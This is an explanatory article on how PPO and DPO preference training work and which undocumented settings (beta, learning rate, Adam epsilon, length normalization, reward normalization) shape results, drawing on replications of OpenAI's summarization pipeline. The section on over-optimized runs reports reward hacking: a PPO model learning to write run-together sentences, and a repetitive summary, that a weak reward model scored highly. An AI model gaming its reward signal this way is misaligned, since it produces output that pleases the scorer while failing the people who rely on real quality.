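# Implementation details that determine the outcome of open DPO and PPO training

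## How PPO and DPO train a model, and which choices papers leave out

Preference training is a late stage of language model development, in which developers move the model towards the responses that people, or other models acting as judges, prefer. Before this, the model goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on example answers to prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, to produce the SFT model. The SFT model can follow a request, but it has only learned to imitate. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation loss does not distinguish between a made-up fact and an inexact synonym.

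Preference training instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers.

Teams that train open-weight models mostly use proximal policy optimization (PPO) or direct preference optimization (DPO) to improve a model with these pairs. Both are meant to make preferred responses more likely without letting the model drift far from where it started. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence between the trained model's output distribution and that of a frozen reference model, typically the SFT model.

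### The PPO loop

PPO needs a reward model, a network that gives a response a single score. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, built theirs from the SFT model by adding one linear layer that outputs a number (the reward head). They then trained it on preference pairs with this loss:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers it is 0.73. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished model's scores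 so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Shifting or rescaling scores like this is called reward normalization.

Now the loop starts. The model in training begins as a copy of the SFT model, receives a batch of prompts and samples a response to each, ideally until it produces the EOS token, which marks the end of a response. The reward model scores the finished text, and the trainer subtracts a penalty for drift:

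$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $k$ is the KL coefficient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, applies the KL penalty at every token and adds the reward model's score once, at the end. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the summarization pipeline with open models. One completion from its logs follows this pattern, with 4.5 at the EOS token and only KL penalties before it.

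The final KL divergence is sensitive to the KL coefficient $k$. Stiennon and colleagues list three runs that started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same reward model. The final KL divergence was 3.8 with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07, and 19.0 with 0.05. A published coefficient means little by itself, because doubling every reward score changes the balance between reward and penalty just as halving $k$ does.

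One score for a whole response gives no hint of which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a value model alongside, which predicts at each token the total reward still to come. Stiennon and colleagues gave it its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained model early in training, and they started it from the reward model. The difference between what happened and what the value model predicted is the advantage:

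$$A_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^j \delta_{t+j}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward at that token, including its KL penalty. If the prediction rises from 2.0 before a token to 2.6 after it, and the token carries no reward, then $\delta_t$ is +0.6 with $\gamma = 1$, which means the response improved at that token. The advantage is the sum of $\delta_t$ and all later $\delta$ values, with less weight on distant ones. Stiennon and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.

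The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so, within limits. With $\rho_t$ for the token's new probability divided by its probability at sampling time, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Huang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the model sampled a token with probability 0.20 and the token turned out well, raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.24. Above that the objective is flat, so training on that token stops raising its probability. After four passes over the batch, the trainer samples new responses. The summarization work repeated this for a million responses.

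### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and ask which model would maximize it exactly. There is a closed answer:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Beta ($\beta$) sits where the KL coefficient sat. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is too expensive to estimate in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

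$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

where $h^*(y)$ is a log-ratio: the logarithm of the response's probability under the ideal model $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference model.

The reward-model loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)$$

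$h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio, computed with the model being trained instead of the ideal one. Each of the two log-ratios measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model, and their difference is the margin. Beta multiplies the margin, and the logistic function converts the result into a predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the probability is small.

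Each gradient step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly count more than pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this weight, and on summarization the model produced text that degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

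DPO thus needs no separate reward model, value model or sampling during training. The drawback, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, is that the model learns only from a fixed set of old responses, not from those it currently generates. The two methods share an ideal solution, but real training runs may still produce different models.

### One preference pair in numbers

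In this example, a prompt has a chosen response of 40 tokens and a rejected response of 25. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. All values are invented, and the middle row shows the model after some training.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60.0 | −45.0 |
| Log-probability, model in training | −58.0 | −46.0 |
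| Log-ratio | +2.0 | −1.0 |

The margin is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. With beta at 0.1, the input to the logistic function is 0.3 and the output is 0.574, which gives a loss of 0.554. Before the first step the two models were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693, as it is for any pair at the start. The chosen response is still far less probable than the rejected one (a log-probability of −58 against −46), but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the change relative to the reference model.

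With beta at 0.5, the same margin gives a predicted probability of 0.818 and a loss of 0.201, so widening it further would lower the loss only a little. With a small beta, the margin must be wider to reach the same loss, so training moves the model further from the reference.

The loss would be the same if training had lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, the chosen one to −62 and the rejected one to −50. The log-ratios would then be −2 and −5, and the margin would still be 3.0. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO lowering the probability of both responses, the rejected one more, as one of the method's core issues.

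Response length also affects the loss, because a longer response has more terms in its log-ratio sum. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. The pair above then has log-ratios of 0.05 and −0.04, and with beta still at 0.1 the loss is 0.689, almost what it was before training. Getting the loss back to 0.554 would require raising beta to about 3.3. A reported beta is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also says whether it used length normalization.

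### Where the choices enter

| Choice | In PPO | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | Size of the reward model's scores relative to the KL penalty | No separate scores; beta times the log-ratio takes their place |
| KL coefficient or beta | Weight of the KL penalty | Factor on the margin |
| Learning rate | Step size for the reward model, the value model and the model in training | Step size for the model in training |
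| Response length | Limit on sampled responses, and the score for one without an EOS token | Number of terms in each sum, and the divisor if there is one |
| Reference model | KL penalty | Both log-ratios |
| Chat template | Prompts for sampling, and input to the reward model | Token sequence of prompt and responses |
| Loss mask | Tokens that count in the update | Tokens that count in each sum |

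The chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into one token sequence, with markers for the speaker's role and the end of each turn. The loss mask specifies which token positions count in the loss. Huang and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of also using the end-of-sequence (EOS) token to pad short sequences, because a mask that drops the padding then drops the real EOS token too, and the model does not learn to stop.

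Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that produced the responses as the reference model when they have it. Public preference data often comes from models that are no longer available. In that case, they fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference.

### What "undocumented" can mean

Sometimes a paper omits the information entirely. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO on a million responses, but the training set has only 116,722 prompts, and they don't say how they reused them. Huang and colleagues made what they call an educated guess that the prompts were shuffled, all used, and then shuffled again. They also had to infer what score a summary without an EOS token received.

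Other details appear only in code. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts), an earlier replication of OpenAI's 2019 work, describes one example, a line that divides the model's raw token scores by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. In an informal test without that line, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

A paper can also be wrong, or at least misleading. Stiennon and colleagues write that the reward head's initial weights are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. Huang and colleagues found $1/\sqrt{d+1}$ in OpenAI's code and reported a minor typo in the paper. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with $d = 2048$, the two numbers differ by a factor of 45. Whether this is an error depends on notation. ICLR Blogposts, which reports the same typo, uses the standard deviation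 as the second argument of $\mathcal{N}$, while many textbooks use the variance. A variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so in the textbook notation the paper and the code agree. A reader who took the printed number for a standard deviation would still start with weights 45 times too small.

The DPO paper contains a more obvious error. Its appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses while deriving the gradient, and the last line gives the most weight to pairs the model already orders correctly, which is the reverse of the formula in the main text. This one does little harm because training software computes the gradient from the loss.

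Papers can report a setting without explaining how to choose it. Rafailov and colleagues use a default beta of 0.1, a batch size of 64, and a learning rate of 1e-6 after 150 steps of warm-up. For Reddit summarization they change beta to 0.5, and the appendix gives no reason. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on the same task with a beta of 0.05, to match their KL coefficient in PPO. The two summarization values differ by a factor of ten, and neither paper gives a newcomer enough information to choose between them.

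The newcomer lacks tacit know-how, the working knowledge that practitioners have but the published description leaves out. For example, Rafailov and colleagues advertised DPO as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning. Lambert recalls a delay after its release while the community worked out the right data and settings, "specifically, surprisingly low learning rates". The DPO paper's appendix had listed a low learning rate all along, but people still had to discover that it mattered.

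Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the initial model and the data. Ivison and colleagues measured gains of up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness from high-quality preference data, and of at most 2.5% in mathematics from using PPO instead of DPO. But they measured these gains using settings that already worked, and they found that tuning the KL coefficient was important for performance. Their figures don't measure how much of the gain a team would lose by training on the same data with the wrong beta, mask or reference model.

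## What the DPO loss implies about beta, learning rate and response length

Part of the missing advice on beta follows from the loss itself, before anyone trains a model. Write $D$ for the margin. The DPO loss on one pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta D})$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient on the model's weights is this number times the gradient of $D$, so the number's size determines how strongly the pair affects the model. Before the first step, $D$ is 0 and the size is $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 with beta at 0.1 and 0.005 with beta at 0.01. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so cutting beta to a tenth changes the first step exactly as cutting the learning rate to a tenth would.

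Beta also sits inside the logistic function, where it controls how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the model learns to order it correctly. With beta at 0.1, a pair that the model orders wrongly, with a margin of −30, gets 20 times the weight of one that it orders correctly, with a margin of +30. With beta at 0.01, it gets only 1.35 times the weight. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a filter, because a large beta all but removes well-separated pairs from training. The paper uses this to explain an earlier finding that data with larger gaps between the two responses favours a larger beta.

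### Two readings of beta

On the usual reading, a small beta lets the model move further from the reference model. This follows from the ideal solution. If labelers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta D) = 0.73$, which means $\beta D = 1$. The margin $D$ is then 10 when beta is 0.1 and 100 when beta is 0.01.

Recent papers disagree about what beta does. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate beta for every pair, gives the reverse reading, in which larger values force stronger updates and smaller ones keep the model closer to the reference. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, write that beta only rescales gradients and doesn't change where training would settle. That isn't true in general, because the settling point in the 73% example moves with $1/\beta$.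 The other two readings are compatible if one describes where training settles and the other describes how fast it gets there.

A preference dataset usually lists each pair once, with one label. For such a pair taken alone, no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever beta is. How large the margin gets therefore depends on when training stops.

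### Where training stops

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a single-author preprint from August, turns this into a formula. He assumes that training on a pair effectively ends once its pull falls below a tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance stands for everything that halts a real run, such as noise between batches, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$ equal to $\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

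$$D^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The pull on a fresh pair is $\beta/2$. If beta is less than twice the tolerance $\tau$, the pull is too weak from the start and the model stays where it is. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, the stopping margin first rises steeply with beta, because the pull has room to fall before it reaches the tolerance. At larger values of beta, the factor $1/\beta$ outweighs this effect and the margin shrinks. Differentiating the formula shows that the margin peaks at about $0.28/\tau$, when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance.

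At a fixed learning rate, then, lowering beta increases the model's distance from the reference model up to a peak, and lowering it further reduces the distance. In Kruzhilov's derivation, the tolerance is a noise level divided by the learning rate and by the squared size of the margin's gradient, so a higher learning rate would move the peak to a smaller beta if the noise stayed the same. The noise would probably not stay the same, since larger steps usually bring larger random movements too.

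To test the formula, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter open model, on about 36,000 human preference pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. He used plain SGD with a learning rate of 2e-4, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The main comparison used four values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.01, with five random seeds each. At the first logged step, the average gradient divided by beta was constant within about 2% over this twentyfold range. The chain rule guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the code computes the loss correctly.

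The final KL divergence is more informative. Per generated token, it was 0.83 with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01, so the usual reading, that a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference, holds between these two values. But the divergence was only 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.04 at 0.0005, where it should have been higher still under that reading. A denser sweep with one to five seeds per value measured the whole curve. The table compares some of its results with the formula, using Kruzhilov's fitted tolerance of 0.00064.

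| Beta | Stopping margin in the formula | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 380 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 429 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 269 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 103 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measurements rise and fall as the formula predicts, and they peak about where the fitted curve does. The heights are off by a factor of about three over much of the range, which Kruzhilov expects, since the formula gives a ceiling for one pair and the measurement averages over many. The model also moved in the dead zone. At 0.001, where the formula allows no movement, it drifted further in KL than it did at 0.04. Kruzhilov fitted the tolerance to the same sweep that he compares with the formula, and he calls the agreement an internal consistency check. I would therefore trust the shape of the curve but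 not the exact multiples of the tolerance.

### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 with beta at 0.01 and a margin of 50 with beta at 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved its log-ratios twice as far apart. Losses from runs with different betas are therefore not comparable. In the table above, a pair with its run's mean margin would have a loss of 0.58 at beta 0.002 and 0.27 at beta 0.04, although the run at beta 0.002 has separated its pairs four times as widely.

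Whole loss curves can coincide in this way. Under SGD, each step changes the margin in proportion to the learning rate times beta. This product is the same for two runs if one has half the beta and twice the learning rate of the other. By the stopping argument, both runs should also stop at the same value of $\beta D$. Their losses then match, but the run with the smaller beta has twice the margin.

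Kruzhilov tried this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labeled preferences, again with Qwen3-4B and SGD. One setting used a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 1e-3, and the other used a beta of 0.02 and a learning rate of 5e-4. After six epochs, the validation loss averaged over four seeds was 0.5210 for the first setting and 0.5219 for the second. The KL divergence per token was 0.81 with the smaller beta and 0.28 with the larger.

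The run with the smaller beta moved the model further but produced worse answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model (here Qwen2.5-14B) compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its length-controlled win rate was 48.6%, against 62.4% for the other run. The peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep therefore marks the greatest movement and can't be used to choose the best beta.

In single-seed comparisons, the KL divergence differed by a factor of about 10 on HelpSteer3 and of 6 to 8 with a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, again with nearly equal validation losses. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which is noisier, the losses matched less closely, differing by up to 0.03, and the KL divergence differed by a factor of two to three. Liao and colleagues likewise saw similar training curves but sharply different benchmark scores when they varied beta on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

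A team that picks beta by the lowest validation loss is thus partly comparing units of measurement. It can instead measure the KL divergence directly, or compute the validation loss of every run with one fixed beta, as Kruzhilov does with a value of 1 and without the reference model. He also proposes a change to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta D}}{2}$$

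For any positive beta, this loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but its gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin starts at a magnitude of one half regardless of beta. This makes the loss curve easier to read. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the two losses trained similar models. Over eight paired seeds on HelpSteer3, the length-controlled win rates were 55.5% with the new loss and 54.7% with the DPO loss, a difference well within the noise.

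### What AdamW cancels

The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW, a variant of Adam, and plain SGD is rarely used. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient ($m$) and another of the squared gradient ($v$). It moves the weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times $m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) lists as one of the method's advantages that rescaling the gradients doesn't change the size of its updates.

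For DPO this means that the factor beta drops out. Write the gradient as $\beta h$, where $h$ is everything else in it. Then $m$ carries a factor of $\beta$, and so does $\sqrt{v}$. Dividing both by beta leaves

$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{m_h}{\sqrt{v_h} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

where $m_h$ and $v_h$ are the same averages computed from $h$. Beta survives outside $h$ only in the term $\epsilon/\beta$. As long as that term is small next to $\sqrt{v_h}$, the step size doesn't depend on the factor in front. When beta is so small that the term dominates, the step becomes proportional to beta again, as under SGD.

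Kruzhilov used the logged gradients of two runs with $\epsilon$ at 1e-8 to estimate the crossover, the beta at which AdamW's step has shrunk to half. At the start of training, it was about 6.5e-7 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 1.1e-5 for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Ordinary betas of 0.01 to 0.2 are at least 900 times higher. His AdamW runs were consistent with these estimates: with beta at 1e-6 or less, the loss stayed near 0.693 and the model stayed near the reference, while a run with beta at 0.001 clearly learned.

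*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open model family, notes that PyTorch sets the constant $\epsilon$ to 1e-8 by default but some popular training code sets it to 1e-5. The larger value raises the crossover a thousandfold. For the Mamba-2 run, the crossover would be at a beta of about 0.011, so training with a beta of 0.01 would start with steps less than half the intended size. For the Qwen run, steps at the same beta would be only about 6% smaller than intended. The crossover falls as gradients grow during training, so the slowdown occurs mostly early on.

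Larger models may be more affected by $\epsilon$. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator of the update whenever gradients fall below it. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports gradients near 1e-8 in its largest runs, which shrank the updates. Neither paper's experiments used DPO, where beta makes the gradients even smaller.

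With the default $\epsilon$, the dead zone and the SGD peak therefore don't help in choosing beta for an ordinary AdamW recipe. The SGD rule of doubling the learning rate when halving beta doesn't help either, because under AdamW it would simply double the step. But AdamW cannot cancel the relative weight of different pairs. A small beta still keeps learned pairs active for longer, so the usual reading that it permits more drift applies again. The warning about comparing losses follows from algebra alone and holds for any optimizer.

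Kruzhilov's measurements cover three datasets and LoRA-trained models with up to about 4 billion parameters. The formula for the step also applies to full fine-tuning, but his crossover values don't transfer directly because the gradients differ.

### How response length enters

Standard DPO sums over tokens, so a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$, and lowers that of every token in the rejected response with the same weight. A pair of 500-token responses contributes ten times as many of these per-token terms to the gradient as a pair of 50-token responses.

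The long pair also loses influence on training sooner. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.01 in both pairs. The margin is then 10 for the long pair and 1 for the short one. With beta at 0.1, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins is 0.73 for the long pair and 0.52 for the short one.

Unequal lengths within a pair also distort the margin. If the log-probability of every token in both responses shifts by the same amount $c$, the margin changes by $c$ times the difference in length. With 500 chosen tokens, 300 rejected tokens and a shift of +0.01, the margin grows by 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. When the chosen response is shorter, a uniform downward shift also increases the margin.

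Length-normalized DPO removes this distortion. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, its loss is

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta_n}{|y_c|}\,h_\theta(y_c) - \frac{\beta_n}{|y_r|}\,h_\theta(y_r)\right)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is again the log-ratio of a whole response, and $\beta_n$ is the normalized beta. A uniform shift now adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. Only experiments can show whether the resulting models are better. Each response has an effective ordinary beta of $\beta_n/|y|$, so a normalized beta of 5 equals an ordinary beta of 0.01 for a response of 500 tokens and 0.1 for a response of 50.

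| Tokens in each response | Ordinary beta equal to a normalized 5 | Normalized beta equal to an ordinary 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 20 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 200 |

A length-normalized beta is exactly equivalent to an ordinary beta only when both responses have the same length. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 250, a normalized beta of 5 amounts to 0.01 for the chosen response and 0.02 for the rejected one, which no single ordinary beta reproduces. Across a dataset with short and long answers, one normalized beta corresponds to a range of ordinary betas. This variation changes the weight of one pair relative to another, so AdamW doesn't cancel it.

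The same division explains the large betas in work on SimPO, a method related to DPO that divides by length and has no reference model. Fan and colleagues ran SimPO with betas of 2 and 10, compared with DPO's 0.1. For 200-token responses, these amount to 0.01 and 0.05.

A beta chosen for one form of the loss does not suit the other. An ordinary DPO beta of 0.1, used in length-normalized code, is equivalent to 0.0002 in ordinary DPO for 500-token responses. To lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.554, the model would have to open a gap of 3 in average log-ratio per token, for instance by making each chosen token 4.5 times as probable and dividing each rejected token's probability by 4.5. AdamW would still take steps of normal size, and the loss would do almost nothing to slow them as the margin grew. Using a length-normalized beta of 5 in ordinary DPO has the opposite effect. Once the margin in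 summed log-ratios reaches 1, the pair's gradient weight falls to about 1% of its starting value. In a pair of 500-token responses, the average token's log-probability has then changed by only 0.001, even though the loss of 0.007 makes the preference look thoroughly learned.

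## Reproducing OpenAI's PPO pipeline, and what reward normalization does

Reward models differ in the zero point and spread of their scores, which is a problem for PPO. Two replications led by Shengyi Huang, from October 2023 and March 2024, show how OpenAI's early code handled this, along with many smaller details that the company's papers left out.

### The 2019 code and its optimizer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues started from the code for OpenAI's 2019 preference-training work, which tuned GPT-2 models on stylistic tasks such as sentiment and descriptiveness. The code depends on TensorFlow 1, which doesn't work on newer A100 GPUs, and they could get it running only on eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar datasets. Their PyTorch version produced learning curves nearly identical to the original's on the stylistic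 tasks.

The optimizer caused an unexpected difference. PyTorch and TensorFlow both offer Adam and both let the user set the small constant $\epsilon$, but they add it at different points. Adam's running averages start at zero, so both frameworks correct for this in the early steps. PyTorch adds $\epsilon$ after correcting the average of squared gradients, and TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, the denominators of the update are

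$$\text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon\sqrt{1-b^t} \qquad\qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step number and $b$ is the decay rate of the average, usually 0.999. At the first step the square root is 0.032, so an $\epsilon$ of 1e-5 in PyTorch acts like one of 3.2e-7 in TensorFlow. After 1,000 steps the square root is 0.80 and the gap has mostly closed. PyTorch therefore takes larger steps early in training wherever gradients are small enough for $\epsilon$ to matter.

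To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them for two epochs with each version of Adam.

| | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL between old and new model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
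| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the same data and the same nominal $\epsilon$, PyTorch's Adam moved the model about six times as far in KL as TensorFlow's. This made little difference to performance on the smallest GPT-2, but on GPT-2 XL the KL divergence from the reference model spiked early and reached 17.5 in one seed. Readers therefore can't tell how large the first updates were from "Adam with $\epsilon$ = 1e-5" unless the paper also names the framework.

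The 2023 team didn't try to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results. One run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour, and training was brittle. Huang and colleagues show one response that keeps repeating "We're dating now". The reward model gave it +2.09, and its total reward was still +1.50 after the penalty for a KL of 19.45.

### The summarization pipeline with open models

Huang and colleagues' 2024 replication used Pythia, a family of open models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds. They used one learning rate, 3e-6, for the SFT model, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate value at each stage. Using a single rate makes the work easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that 3e-6 is the best value for any of the three stages.

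Huang and colleagues found much of what the 2020 paper omits in OpenAI's code. For example, when a Reddit post exceeds 512 tokens, the code drops the last paragraph instead of cutting a sentence in half. The released model's summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with an EOS token, so they suspect that OpenAI sampled exactly 48 tokens, cut the text at the first EOS token, and replaced the score with −1 if there was no EOS token. The −1 is a guess based on the 2019 work.

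The 2023 and 2024 replications interpret OpenAI's released code differently. The 2023 replication reports that the 2020 code stops sampling at the EOS token, while the 2024 replication describes a model that keeps sampling and a trainer that discards everything after that token. The reward model receives the same text either way. A second difference could matter more. The 2023 replication reports that OpenAI's code reads the score one token before the EOS token, while the 2024 pipeline reads it at the EOS token. Neither replication tested whether this changes the trained model.

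Other details are easier to justify. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, has to be off in PPO because it makes the same model give the same token a slightly different probability at each pass. Suppose a token's log-probability is −2.0 in the sampling pass and −1.8 in the first training pass. The probability ratio is then 1.22, which exceeds PPO's upper limit of 1.2 even though the model's weights haven't changed. The same noise affects the KL penalty. OpenAI's 2019 code turned dropout off for PPO, and Huang and colleagues also turned it off for the SFT and reward models.

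The best way to initialize the value model is less clear. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's pipeline and started with a copy of the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first updates and reduced drift. However, the reward model's training loss applies only at the EOS token, and its outputs at all other positions are by-products that are almost always negative. In one printed response, the output is −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 two tokens before the end, 0.24 at the last ordinary token and 0.65 at the EOS token. Until it had learned better, a value model that starts this way would badly underestimate the final reward for most of the response and credit the last few tokens with large improvements simply because they come near the end. The 2019 code instead set the value head's weights to zero, so the first predictions were all 0. Huang and colleagues did not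 compare the two methods.

### Win rates and over-optimized runs

GPT-3.5 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones, and chose those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model nearly 80% of the time. Win rates rose with model size, and both the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPO summaries were longer than those of the SFT models, and win rates increased with length, so length could explain part of the gain. But PPO also beat the SFT models among summaries of similar length.

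In two runs, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. The KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose the model's summaries over the human ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs ended with higher total rewards, which PPO maximizes, than the other runs. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the total, so the reward model must have given the run-together text more than that.

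The reward model was probably the cause of the weakness. On held-out human judgments, the 1-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred summary 62.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the largest. The 1-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. Part of the low win rate may therefore have arisen because the reward model and the judge disagreed, although few human readers would want summaries without spaces either.

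PPO can avoid this failure even with a small reward model. Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer*, the June 2024 documentation of PPO in the TRL training library, describes a run that started from the replication's 1-billion-parameter SFT and reward models. GPT-3.5 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the human ones 52.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the SFT model's.

### DPO's implicit reward

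A DPO model can also serve as a reward model, with beta times the log-ratio of a response as its implicit reward. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and across all four seeds.

They suspect three causes. First, the reward model's loss applies to one token per response, whereas DPO's applies to every token. Second, DPO's loss includes the coefficient beta, set here to 0.05. Third, a reward model can change its score greatly by adjusting one linear layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. During DPO training, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses generally fell.

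The optimizer may also have contributed to the gap. Both kinds of training used AdamW with $\epsilon$ set to 1e-5, so the factor beta may have shortened DPO's steps relative to the reward model's at the same learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each would show how much of the gap is due to DPO itself.

### The zero point and the score of −1

OpenAI normalized its reward models differently in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 code multiplied each score by a gain and added a bias, so that the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on text sampled from the pretrained model. If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5. In its 2020 summarization work, OpenAI only shifted the scores, so that human-written summaries averaged 0. In 2024, Huang and colleagues computed the same shift over the SFT dataset and stored it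 as a bias in the reward head.

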